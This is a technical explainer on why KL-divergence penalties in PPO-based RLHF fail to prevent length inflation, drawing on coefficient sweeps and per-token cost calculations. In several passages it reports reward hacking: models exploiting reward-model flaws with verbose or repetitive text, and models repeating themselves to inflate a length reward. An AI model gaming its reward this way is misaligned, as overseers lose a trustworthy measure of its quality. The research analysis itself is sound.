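# Why KL-divergence penalties fail to prevent length inflation in PPO-based RLHF

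## How PPO-based RLHF works, what the KL penalty does, and how a response ends

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A second model learns to predict those judgements and scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Much of the early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. Models tend to give longer answers after this training. Some of the added length is useful, but length inflation is growth in response length during RLHF without a matching gain in quality.

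The training objective already contains a term that looks as if it should prevent this, the KL penalty. It is named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the penalty lowers the reward in proportion to how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty.

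### The three training stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it on example responses, often written by people, so that it answers prompts in the desired form. PPO starts from the resulting SFT model. Developers also keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and use it to compute the KL penalty.

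In the second stage people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split in people's preferences, and a one-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time. The score applies to the whole response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an early OpenAI experiment, found that its reward models' scores partway through a response were almost always negative. It treated only the score at the last token as valid, because the reward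 model was trained only on that one.

In the third stage, PPO, the model writes a batch of responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers it for tokens that led to a worse one. Another network, the value model or critic, provides the expectation by predicting from a partial response how much reward is still to come. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses those predictions to spread credit for the final score over the earlier tokens.

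PPO's clipping rule also discourages large changes, so it is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set fraction, 20 percent in Huang and colleagues' setup, from its value when the model wrote the current batch. But clipping applies to each round of updates separately, and small changes can add up over many rounds. Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses in batches of 512, or about 2,000 rounds. The KL penalty, by contrast, measures the total distance from the reference model.

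### The objective and the reward at each token

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. PPO tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_T\big]$$

where both averages run over prompts and over responses that the model in training writes itself. Each $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the token $y_t$: the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens before $y_t$, written $y_{<t}$. A token that has become twice as likely has a log-ratio of 0.69, and one whose probability has not changed has a log-ratio of zero. The second average is the sequence KL, the expected sum of the log-ratios over a whole response, and its unit is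 the nat because the logarithms are natural.

The KL coefficient β sets how many points are subtracted from the reward-model score per nat of KL divergence, so its value means little without the scale of the scores. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used the same value except in runs with larger reward models, where 0.0325 worked better. Some early work let β vary during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore set a target for the sequence KL and used a controller that raised β by at most 2 percent per update whenever the measured KL exceeded the target. Most recent implementations keep β constant, according to *Unpacking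 DPO and PPO*.

PPO needs a reward for every token, whereas the reward model supplies one number per response. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard solution:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \times \text{log-ratio}_t & \text{for } t < T\\[2pt] R(x,y) - \beta \times \text{log-ratio}_t & \text{for } t = T\end{cases}$$

Each token receives its own share of the penalty, and the last token also receives the score. Implementations differ in how they estimate and normalize the penalty. For instance, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes a penalty at each step equal to the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, whereas the formula above uses the log-ratio for the sampled token alone.

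To illustrate the sum, suppose β is 0.05, the reward model gives a four-token response a score of 1.50, and the two models assign the probabilities below. All the numbers are invented. The fourth token is the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, a special token that marks the end of the response.

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Penalty part | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
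| Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.405 | −0.020 | – | −0.020 |
| it | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.095 | −0.005 | – | −0.005 |
| does | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.288 | +0.014 | – | +0.014 |
| EOS | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.182 | −0.009 | 1.50 | +1.491 |
| Sum | | | +0.395 | −0.020 | 1.50 | 1.480 |

The third token has become less likely than it was under the reference model, so its log-ratio is negative and it receives a small bonus. The log-ratios in a whole response can also have a negative sum. The average of this sum over responses sampled from the trained model is the sequence KL, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. For example, suppose a single position has two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and training shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, but the trained model picks the first token four times as often, so the average is 0.8 ×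 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about +0.19 nats.

RLHF implementations usually leave later rewards undiscounted, as Shen and colleagues note, so the per-token rewards add up to exactly the score minus β times the summed log-ratios, and a token's position in the response doesn't affect how much its reward counts. Huang and colleagues print the rewards from one of their runs, which follow the pattern in the table, with 4.50 from the reward model at the EOS token and KL penalties at every other token.

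The early papers did not list controlling length among their reasons for the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons: the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the same two. Ziegler and colleagues added a third for tasks in which a model continued a passage in a given style. Their human judges rated only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Those continuations were always 24 tokens long, so their length could not have drifted, whatever the penalty did.

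### How a response ends

A language model generates tokens until it samples the EOS token or reaches the generation cap, the maximum number of tokens the training code allows. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the EOS token as the only one that carries the reward model's score in PPO training. Below the cap, the length of a response depends on whether the model samples the EOS token or another token at each position. The stopping probability is the probability that the model assigns to the EOS token at a given position.

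Models learn when to stop the same way they learn to predict any other token. In supervised fine-tuning, each example response ends with an EOS token, which the model learns to predict. Huang and colleagues note that many training scripts also use the EOS token as padding, the filler that brings all the responses in a batch to equal length, and leave padding out of the training loss. This removes the real EOS tokens from the loss too, so the model never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing without stopping.

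Small stopping probabilities are enough to produce responses of ordinary length. If the stopping probability were 0.01 at every position, the mean length would be 1/0.01, or 100 tokens including the EOS token. Half of responses would end within 69 tokens, and about 13 percent would run past 200. With a stopping probability of 0.005, the mean would be 200 tokens. In a real model, the stopping probability varies widely, from close to zero in the middle of a sentence to much higher at places where an answer could reasonably end. The constant case still shows how lowering the probability by half a percentage point at every position can double the length of a typical response.

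PPO can change the probability of stopping just as it changes any other token probability. If longer responses score higher, the updates will favour continuing at points where the SFT model would have stopped. The KL penalty has no separate term for length, so it reflects this change only through the log-ratios of the tokens the model samples.

### Why the penalty seemed likely to hold length down

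In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of response length in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried a higher KL coefficient as a remedy for length inflation, on the common expectation that "closer to the initial distribution should mean closer to the initial length". If the sequence KL were zero, the two models would give every response the same probability, so their length distributions would be identical. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, covers nonzero values. Because a response determines its own length, the KL divergence between the two models' length distributions can't exceed the sequence KL. A tight enough limit on the sequence KL therefore also limits how much the length distribution can change. A simpler version of the argument is that the penalty is summed over tokens, so a longer response has more tokens at which it can be penalized.

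Neither version gives the number of nats needed to make responses 50% longer, or shows whether the resulting penalty at a typical β is large or small compared with the increase in score that the extra text can bring.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, to limit the influence of length on quality. Their models still learned to write longer summaries, despite the KL penalty. The extra length explained about a third of the gap in human preference between their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model and the supervised model of the same size, leaving two thirds for other improvements. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the SFT model summarized a post about unwelcome feelings for a friend in 18 words and the PPO model used 31. The longer summary also mentions the writer's five-year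 relationship, and the reward model scored it more than six points higher. Whether those 13 extra words count as inflation is a matter of judgement, as it will be in many individual cases.

Singhal and colleagues listed six earlier papers, including one by Stiennon and colleagues, in which outputs grew longer after RLHF, and remarked that the field had largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. Outputs also grew at several values of β in their own runs and in later ones. A large enough coefficient must restrain length, because it restrains every change to the model, including the changes that RLHF is meant to produce. The coefficients people use in practice are small enough to let the model learn from the reward model. What needs explaining is why, at these values, a penalty that applies to every token, including the EOS token, does so little to keep responses from getting longer.

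## Experiments that raise the KL coefficient and measure length

The most direct test of whether the KL penalty limits length is to train the same model with different coefficients and measure its responses. Singhal and colleagues did this on three datasets, with the coefficient β set to 0.04 and 0.12. The higher coefficient removed most of the growth in length on one dataset and none on another. On the third, nearly every response reached the maximum length, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. On all three, the models with the higher coefficient also learned less from the reward model.

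### Tripling the coefficient

Singhal and colleagues used versions of LLaMA-7B that other developers had already fine-tuned with supervised learning. To fit PPO onto two GPUs, they trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

The three datasets differ in subject and in the origin of their preference labels. WebGPT holds about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged answers to open-ended questions. Stack holds technical questions from StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. The experiments used 100,000 pairs from it. RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions that steered one towards being unhelpful.

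Each run lasted 150 to 200 steps with 64 responses per step, so each model trained on roughly 10,000 to 13,000 responses, compared with a million in Huang and colleagues' reproduction. Runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement. The standard KL coefficient, 0.04, gave the best reward and later evaluation results.

After training, Singhal and colleagues sampled 500 responses of up to 256 tokens from each model. They measured quality with AlpacaFarm, whose 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, choose the better of two responses. In the table below, a win rate of 50 percent means the annotators preferred a model's responses as often as the standard PPO model's.

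| Dataset | Model | Mean length (tokens) | Reward-model score | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | SFT | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| WebGPT | PPO, β = 0.04 | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
| WebGPT | PPO, β = 0.12 | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| Stack | SFT | 203 | 0.05 | 42% |
| Stack | PPO, β = 0.04 | 257 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Stack | PPO, β = 0.12 | 250 | 0.30 | 45% |
| RLCD | SFT | 59 | 4.40 | 37% |
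| RLCD | PPO, β = 0.04 | 94 | 5.50 | 50% |
| RLCD | PPO, β = 0.12 | 97 | 5.20 | 43% |

Each dataset has its own reward model, so the scores are comparable only within a dataset.

On WebGPT, raising the KL coefficient prevented most of the length increase. PPO added 130 tokens to the average answer at the standard coefficient and only 20 at the higher one. The true difference may be larger, because answers at the standard coefficient averaged 230 tokens and the 256-token limit presumably cut some of them off.

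On RLCD, tripling the KL coefficient made no visible difference to length. The average rose from 59 tokens to 94 in one run and 97 in the other, a gap too small to interpret, especially with a single figure for each coefficient. However, the responses were far enough below the length limit that a substantial effect would have been visible.

The Stack results can't show whether the penalty failed there too. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, so averages of 257 and 250 mean that almost every response reached the limit or came very close (the extra token is probably a matter of counting). Singhal and colleagues note that their Stack models tended to write without bound after PPO. If one model would have stopped at 300 tokens without the limit and the other at 600, the averages would have looked much the same.

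The higher coefficient also lowered quality, as judged by simulated annotators. On WebGPT and Stack, the SFT model won 42 percent of its comparisons with standard PPO, eight points short of even, and the model trained at β = 0.12 won 45 percent. The higher-coefficient model therefore kept three of the eight points that standard PPO gained over SFT. On RLCD it kept six of thirteen. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that simulated annotators may favour longer answers, so part of the WebGPT loss could reflect shorter text. Length doesn't explain the RLCD loss, because the two PPO models wrote responses of about the same length there and the one with the stronger penalty still lost more often.

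Singhal and colleagues found that raising β above 0.12 impeded convergence. They don't list the values they tried, so it's unclear where learning broke down. But in their setup, even the largest coefficient that allowed PPO to work did not return any of the three models to its original length.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

A shorter average response can mean that a model has found other ways to earn reward, or that it has learned less. Singhal and colleagues developed a measure that helps distinguish these cases. They sorted the SFT and PPO models' responses by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average score from the PPO model's. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more responses, and called the result the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total rise in score gives the share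 of the improvement that a shift towards longer responses does not explain.

For example, suppose responses are sorted into two length buckets. Of 100 SFT responses, 80 are short, with an average score of 0, and 20 are long, with an average score of 1. After PPO, 20 are short, with an average of 0.1, and 80 are long, with an average of 1.1. The overall average has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but the average within each bucket has risen by only 0.1. The non-length reward gain is therefore 0.1, or 14 percent of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the 60 responses that moved from the short bucket to the long one.

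The shares in the actual experiments were as follows.

| Dataset | Share not due to length, β = 0.04 | Share not due to length, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the share of the gain that did not come from length rose with β, but mainly because most of the gain from longer answers had disappeared. The non-length gain was 0.02 points at the standard coefficient and 0.03 at the higher one. The rise in the share is therefore weak evidence that a stronger penalty steers PPO away from length and towards other improvements.

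On RLCD, the share of the gain not due to length fell, because the stronger penalty removed a larger fraction of the other improvements than of the gain from length. The total gain in this analysis was 0.94 points at β = 0.04 and 0.61 at β = 0.12. The shares imply that the part due to length shrank by a little over a quarter, from about 0.68 to 0.49, while the rest shrank by more than half, from about 0.26 to 0.12.

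Stack's shares were the highest and barely changed. Singhal and colleagues attribute the high shares partly to the SFT model, whose answers were already near the length limit, so PPO could gain little by extending them. They also suggest that technical answers may depend more on features other than length.

The measure has two weaknesses. On WebGPT and Stack, response lengths from the SFT model and the standard PPO model overlapped very little, so the comparison within buckets uses few shared buckets. This was one reason for repeating the analysis at the higher coefficient. The measure also attributes all of a longer response's gain in reward to length, even if the added sentences contain useful information. A low share therefore shows that PPO gained reward by writing more, but not how much of the added text was useful.

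The total gains behind the shares also do not match the scores in the first table above for any of the three datasets. On WebGPT, the length analysis gives gains of 0.82 at the standard coefficient and 0.20 at β = 0.12, whereas the scores imply 0.70 and 0.39. The corresponding figures for RLCD are 0.94 and 0.61 against 1.10 and 0.80, and for Stack at the standard coefficient 0.89 against 0.69. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Different samples of responses could be responsible, but the WebGPT gap is large enough to affect the interpretation. At β = 0.12 the model kept about 15 percent of the growth in length. It kept 24 percent of the gain in score according to the length analysis, which is not much better than a proportional loss, but 56 percent according to the first table, which would make the penalty look considerably more selective.

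### A reward for length alone

In another set of runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at 1 when a response has exactly $L$ tokens and falls steadily on either side. The target $L$ is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the SFT averages. One model was trained with the KL penalty and one with β set to zero. These runs give a cleaner test than comparing KL coefficients of 0.04 and 0.12, because the incentive to write more is known exactly and one model has no penalty.

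| Dataset | Target | SFT length | Length with penalty | Length with β = 0 | Win rate against SFT, with penalty | Win rate against SFT, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 156 | 100 | 118 | 167 | 56% | 53% |
| Stack | 250 | 203 | 252 | 248 | 59% | 58% |
| RLCD | 120 | 59 | 98 | 163 | 64% | 51% |

The penalty reduced the growth in response length from 67 tokens to 18 on WebGPT and from 104 to 39 on RLCD. It made no difference on Stack, where the models trained with and without the penalty both ended up almost exactly at the target, which was just below the 256-token limit.

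These results show that the KL penalty has some influence on length but can still allow large increases. With the penalty, the RLCD model still wrote responses 66 percent longer than the SFT model's, about as long as those of standard PPO with a learned reward model.

The WebGPT results are harder to reconcile with the earlier runs. Under the length-only reward, the model with the penalty stopped at 118 tokens, while standard PPO with the learned reward model reached 230. One difference is the amount of reward available, since the same penalty restrains a model more when it has less reward to gain by diverging from the SFT model. Under the length-only formula, lengthening an answer from the SFT average of 100 tokens to the target of 156 gained 0.36 points, and going past the target lost points. Standard PPO raised the learned score by 0.70 points, and its reward model had no built-in length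 target.

The WebGPT and RLCD models without a penalty overshot their targets, although the formula should have discouraged that. This may be partly because training cut responses off at 156 tokens on both datasets, while the evaluation allowed 256. A model that had stopped ending its responses in training could therefore continue past 156 tokens when tested.

The KL penalty also appears to have affected win rates. On RLCD, the model trained without it averaged 163 tokens and won 51 percent of comparisons against the SFT model. With the penalty, the model averaged 98 tokens and won 64 percent, slightly more than standard PPO's 63 percent. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the shorter responses won more often. Choosing the longest of eight SFT responses, which adds length without further training, also won only 52 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive or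 broken text would lie far from the reference model, so the penalty may have forced the model to find longer responses that still read like normal ones. On this account, the penalty affects the kind of text a model adds as well as the amount. Fluent elaboration incurs a smaller penalty than gibberish, and length inflation usually consists of such elaboration.

### Four coefficients in a larger search

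In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested more coefficients, setting β to 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. They started from Vicuna-7B, another fine-tuned model, and trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. They combined each β with three learning rates, three PPO clipping ranges, three batch sizes for sampled responses and three ways of treating the reward. The full grid has 324 combinations, although they did not finish all the runs at the lowest β. Each run lasted 702 steps and updated all the model's weights, so the training was longer and less restricted than in the LoRA runs.

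They used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses to 300 open-ended prompts with those of the original Vicuna model. They calculated a win score as 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/prompts, where 50 means on par with the original. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, they plotted win score against average length and looked at the best score any run reached at each length. This helped them distinguish settings that made responses better from those that only made them longer.

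A larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but the models also stayed closer to the original model and had worse win scores. The same pattern appeared on WebGPT with a different model, dataset and range of coefficients, so the WebGPT result is less likely to be a fluke.

Chen and colleagues report that when they clipped the reward, the choice of β had only a marginal effect on the results for models whose responses were about as long as the original model's, which averaged 220 tokens. Reward clipping (a separate technique from PPO's own clipping rule) limits the reward-model score to a fixed range. With a limit of 2, for instance, a response that scores 5 counts as a 2. Without reward clipping, the results were more sensitive to β. Smaller coefficients could give better results, and some runs with larger coefficients improved a good deal once clipping was added.

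The plots compare win scores at similar lengths, so "marginal" mainly means that no coefficient gave a clear advantage in quality near the original length. It does not mean that β stopped affecting length. Clipping plausibly explains the finding. Once a response reaches the limit, more text earns no further reward but the KL penalty still applies, so clipping has already removed much of the incentive that a larger β would counteract.

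Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with ReMax, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the same KL penalty but has no value model. They first tried β at 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, and most of the trained models generated more than 225 tokens on average. To get a wider spread of lengths, they added closely spaced coefficients between 0.005 and 0.0095, which they would have had little reason to do if β had no effect on length. This evidence is indirect and ReMax isn't PPO, but the two methods maximize the same penalized objective.

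They concluded that tuning PPO helped but gave no simple rule for choosing the settings, and they changed the reward model instead.

### Wider ranges of β

Other studies cover a wider range of coefficients but compare the quality of responses, not their length. They still show what a developer gives up by moving β in either direction.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of KL coefficients, with Llama3-8B trained using PPO at five values of β from 0.0001 to 0.5. The paper uses these runs to test its own method, which penalizes changes inside the model's last layer instead of changes in its token probabilities. GPT-4 compared that method's responses with PPO's at each coefficient, so a high win rate for the new method means PPO did badly.

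| β in PPO | New method's wins and losses, general instructions | New method's wins and losses, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65% / 16% | 64% / 13% |
| 0.001 | 56% / 17% | 63% / 15% |
| 0.01 | 51% / 20% | 61% / 16% |
| 0.1 | 58% / 18% | 57% / 18% |
| 0.5 | 60% / 17% | 63% / 14% |

PPO came closest to the new method at β = 0.01 on general instructions and at 0.1 on summaries, and it did worse at both ends of the range. Miao and colleagues also tracked win rates during training. Plain PPO's win rate fell sharply in the later stages, which they interpret as reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the reward model. Runs with a KL penalty avoided most of this decline but gained less overall. Some of the responses they classified as reward hacking were verbose or repetitive, so a weak penalty probably allowed length inflation along with other faults. A strong penalty would have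 made such faults less likely but also limited the models' improvement.

The best coefficient differed by a factor of ten between the two tasks, even though the model and training method were the same. A value that works in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a narrower comparison, with β from 0.01 to 0.05 and a 13-billion-parameter model. With a reward model of the same size, lowering β sharply reduced average performance across 11 benchmarks. Performance held up better at low β with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The lowest β gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses and a statistical correction adjusts for their length, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so a weaker penalty probably let the model fit those preferences more closely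 at the expense of other abilities. A developer who judged models mainly by comparisons like AlpacaEval 2 would have a reason to lower β, whatever the effect on length.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* also varied the KL coefficient for PPO, on Reddit summaries and on replies to users. It compared the balance between reward and KL divergence, and how often an automated judge preferred one model's responses.

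*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how a company trained its own language model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value model. Without restraints, the model exploited the reward model's bias toward verbose responses. The developers raised the KL coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.01 and also scaled the reward down or up according to how a response's length compared with a baseline. With both changes, average length was 1,220 tokens on one public benchmark and 320 on an internal one. Because the developers made the changes together, these averages don't show how much the KL penalty contributed. They raised β to limit drift from the starting model in general and used the reward scaling to control length.

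### What the sweeps can and can't settle

The KL penalty does affect length, as the WebGPT runs, two of the three length-only comparisons and the *ODIN* search all show. But length still rose in every PPO run with a learned reward model in the table from Singhal and colleagues, including those at β = 0.12. The increase isn't inevitable, since some models in the *ODIN* search ended up with responses of about the original length under particular combinations of settings.

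The size of the effect is much less certain. The two sources that directly examine length under PPO used models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. With learned reward models, one tested two positive coefficients and the other tested four. Singhal and colleagues report one average length per setting, without repeated runs. Chance may have affected those lengths a good deal, since Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences. The averages also don't show whether all the responses grew a little or a few grew enormously.

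The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the reward-model scores, so coefficients can't be compared directly across studies. The highest value in the *ODIN* search, 0.02, is half the standard value in the LLaMA experiments, but it isn't necessarily a weaker penalty. How the training code processes rewards, for example by clipping or rescaling them, also changes the balance between score and penalty.

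The most important gap is the lack of a comparison between models that have learned equally much. A higher β slows or limits learning, and a model that has learned less will usually have lengthened its responses less. The WebGPT model at β = 0.12 might therefore resemble the standard model earlier in training, before most of the growth in length. If so, stopping early would have worked as well as strengthening the penalty. Testing this would require comparing the two models' response lengths when their scores were equal, but Singhal and colleagues give only the final values. The plots in *ODIN* come closer to this test because they compare quality at similar lengths, and they show no general improvement from a larger β.

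A more informative sweep would repeat each run several times, let nearly all responses finish during evaluation, and record length and score throughout training. It would also report how widely the reward-model scores vary, so that readers could judge how strong a given β was. The existing results best support the interpretation that raising β limits length in some settings by limiting how much the model learns overall. The RLCD runs show that it can also reduce learning without changing length.

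## What the penalty charges for each extra token

In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument that the KL penalty should shorten responses. They used PPO to train models on mathematics and coding problems, and they wanted long responses because they expected harder problems to need more intermediate steps. The KL penalty looked like an obstacle because the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token distributions is zero or positive at every position. Each extra token can therefore raise the expected penalty but never lower it, which reduces the reward for longer responses.

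To compensate, they added a reward of −C/n for a response of n tokens, where C is a positive constant, and gave it a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for the correctness of the answer. Each extra token adds less reward as the response grows, so a token added at 400 tokens increases the reward by a sixteenth as much as one added at 100. Even so, some models learned to increase their length reward by repeating themselves.

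The sequence KL equals the expected sum of the divergences at each position. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on multilingual question answering, proves that this holds exactly for responses of varying length if the EOS token counts as a token. Positions after the EOS token add nothing to the sum because the two models' distributions are identical there, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

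Yet the penalty did not always keep responses short in Ye and colleagues' runs. When they rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses got longer on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not develop long, searching responses on mathematics, and neither did Qwen on coding. Ye and colleagues did not compare different values of β, so we can't tell from these results how much the penalty limited response length in those two runs.

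### The cost and benefit of one more token

A longer response can incur a larger penalty and still come out ahead if its reward-model score rises by more. Let $d$ be the average divergence at the added positions, in nats, and let $s$ be the reward slope, the average rise in reward-model score for each extra token. The net gain from one more token is then

$$s - \beta d$$

and lengthening pays whenever this is positive.

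We can roughly estimate the slope from Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, in which standard PPO raised the average score by 0.70 points while adding 130 tokens, or about 0.0054 points per token. We can also assume a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, which is roughly the value at a position where the reference model gives two tokens equal probability and the trained model gives them 66% and 34%.

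| | β = 0.04 | β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gained per extra token | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| Penalty per extra token | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| Score gained over 130 tokens | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Penalty over 130 tokens | 0.26 | 0.78 |

At the standard coefficient, the extra text adds well over twice as much reward as KL penalty, while at the higher coefficient it adds slightly more penalty than reward. This is consistent with the results on WebGPT, where tripling β prevented most of the length growth. However, the divergence used here is an assumption, and a different value would change the coefficient at which the penalty outweighs the reward.

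The same calculation may explain why tripling β made no visible difference on RLCD. Standard PPO gained 1.10 points there over 35 extra tokens, or 0.031 per token, about five times the assumed penalty of 0.006 per token at β = 0.12. If we count only the part of the gain that the length analysis attributed to longer responses, the gain was about 0.02 per token, still more than three times the penalty.

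These slopes are correlational, and a single slope can't describe the whole range of lengths. The WebGPT model trained at β = 0.12 gained 0.39 points with 20 extra tokens, or about 0.02 per token, nearly four times the slope of the standard run. Either the first extra tokens add more points than later ones, or the model also improved in ways unrelated to length. The 256-token limit on responses also adds uncertainty.

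The runs with a length-only reward are a harder test, since the formula fixes the slope exactly. Below the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, each extra token added 1/156, or 0.0064 points, to the reward. With the standard coefficient of 0.04 and an assumed divergence of 0.05 nats per token, the penalty would have subtracted only 0.002, so responses should have grown to the target, but they stopped at 118 tokens. For the penalty to cancel the reward there, each extra token would have had to add about 0.16 nats, three times the assumed figure. Perhaps the added text did diverge that much, or training ended too soon. The calculation also leaves out the penalty for changing the stopping probability, which the model has to do before it can write any extra text.

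### Extra text that costs nothing

The calculation above assumes a fixed divergence per token, but the trained model can lower it. If the model assigns the same next-token probabilities as the reference model at some position, the divergence and the penalty there are both zero.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a theoretical paper on training one model to imitate another, gives an extreme example in which two models disagree sharply at one position and agree at every later one. Suppose one model gives a certain token a probability of 0.9 where the other gives it 0.1, and both spread the remainder evenly over the other tokens. The divergence at that position is 1.76 nats. The later positions add nothing, so the total from that position on is 1.76 nats whether ten more tokens follow or a thousand.

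The trained model and the reference model may disagree only about the EOS token. The trained model usually continues where the reference model would usually end the response, and then writes what the reference model would have written after the same words. The penalty applies to the decision to continue but not to the text that follows. A long extension may need several such decisions, because the reference model is also likely to stop at the end of later sentences. The total penalty then depends on the number of places where the response could have ended, and not directly on the number of tokens.

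This kind of extension is useful to PPO only if the reward model gives it a higher score, which it probably does on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues found a strong correlation there between the length of the SFT model's own answers and their reward scores. Those answers came from the reference model, so PPO could raise the score by producing more of the long ones, without a new style of writing. Some of the correlation may come from questions that call for longer answers, in which case lengthening a given answer would raise its score by less.

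A trained model won't match the reference model exactly in the added text, because training changes its wording as well as its response length. But when β is higher, the model can reduce the penalty either by writing fewer tokens or by keeping its responses long and making the extra tokens closer to the reference model's usual text.

### Adding up the penalty or averaging it

The standard PPO penalty is a sum over tokens. Some related methods divide that sum by the length of the response, so length alone no longer increases the penalty.

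*Distill Where the Student Goes* trains a small model to answer questions in several languages from English documents. It uses an averaged penalty that measures the small model's divergence from a stronger teacher instead of from its own starting point. A lemma in the paper shows that the summed penalty equals the averaged penalty times the length. The paper presents averaging as a remedy for length bias, meaning that a sum can unduly favour short outputs. This same bias toward short outputs was supposed to prevent length inflation in RLHF. The method's reward also includes a small length penalty to discourage runaway outputs.

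With an averaged penalty, padding can even pay. If a response has $n$ tokens and an average divergence of $m$, adding a token with divergence $d$ changes the average by

$$\frac{d-m}{n+1}$$

which is negative whenever the new token diverges less than the existing ones. The table below compares three invented responses. The averaged penalty uses a coefficient of 4, so that both forms start from the same value at 100 tokens.

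| Response | Total divergence (nats) | Average divergence (nats) | Summed penalty, β = 0.04 | Averaged penalty, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 200 tokens at 0.05 nats each | 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The first response plus 100 tokens identical in distribution to the reference model's | 5 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The reference-like padding in the last row doesn't change the summed penalty, but with the averaged penalty it raises the reward by 0.10 points, before counting anything the reward model adds for the extra length.

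An averaged penalty still limits the sequence KL, which can't exceed the generation cap times the expected average per token. But the limit loosens as the cap rises. An average of 0.05 nats per token allows a sequence KL of at most 12.8 nats with a cap of 256 tokens, and about 205 nats with a cap of 4,096.

### Penalties in the reward and penalties in the loss

In the PPO setup described so far, the penalty is part of the reward. Developers can also put it in the loss, the quantity that training reduces by calculating how it changes with each of the model's weights. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, associate the reward placement with PPO-based RLHF and credit GRPO with popularizing the loss placement.

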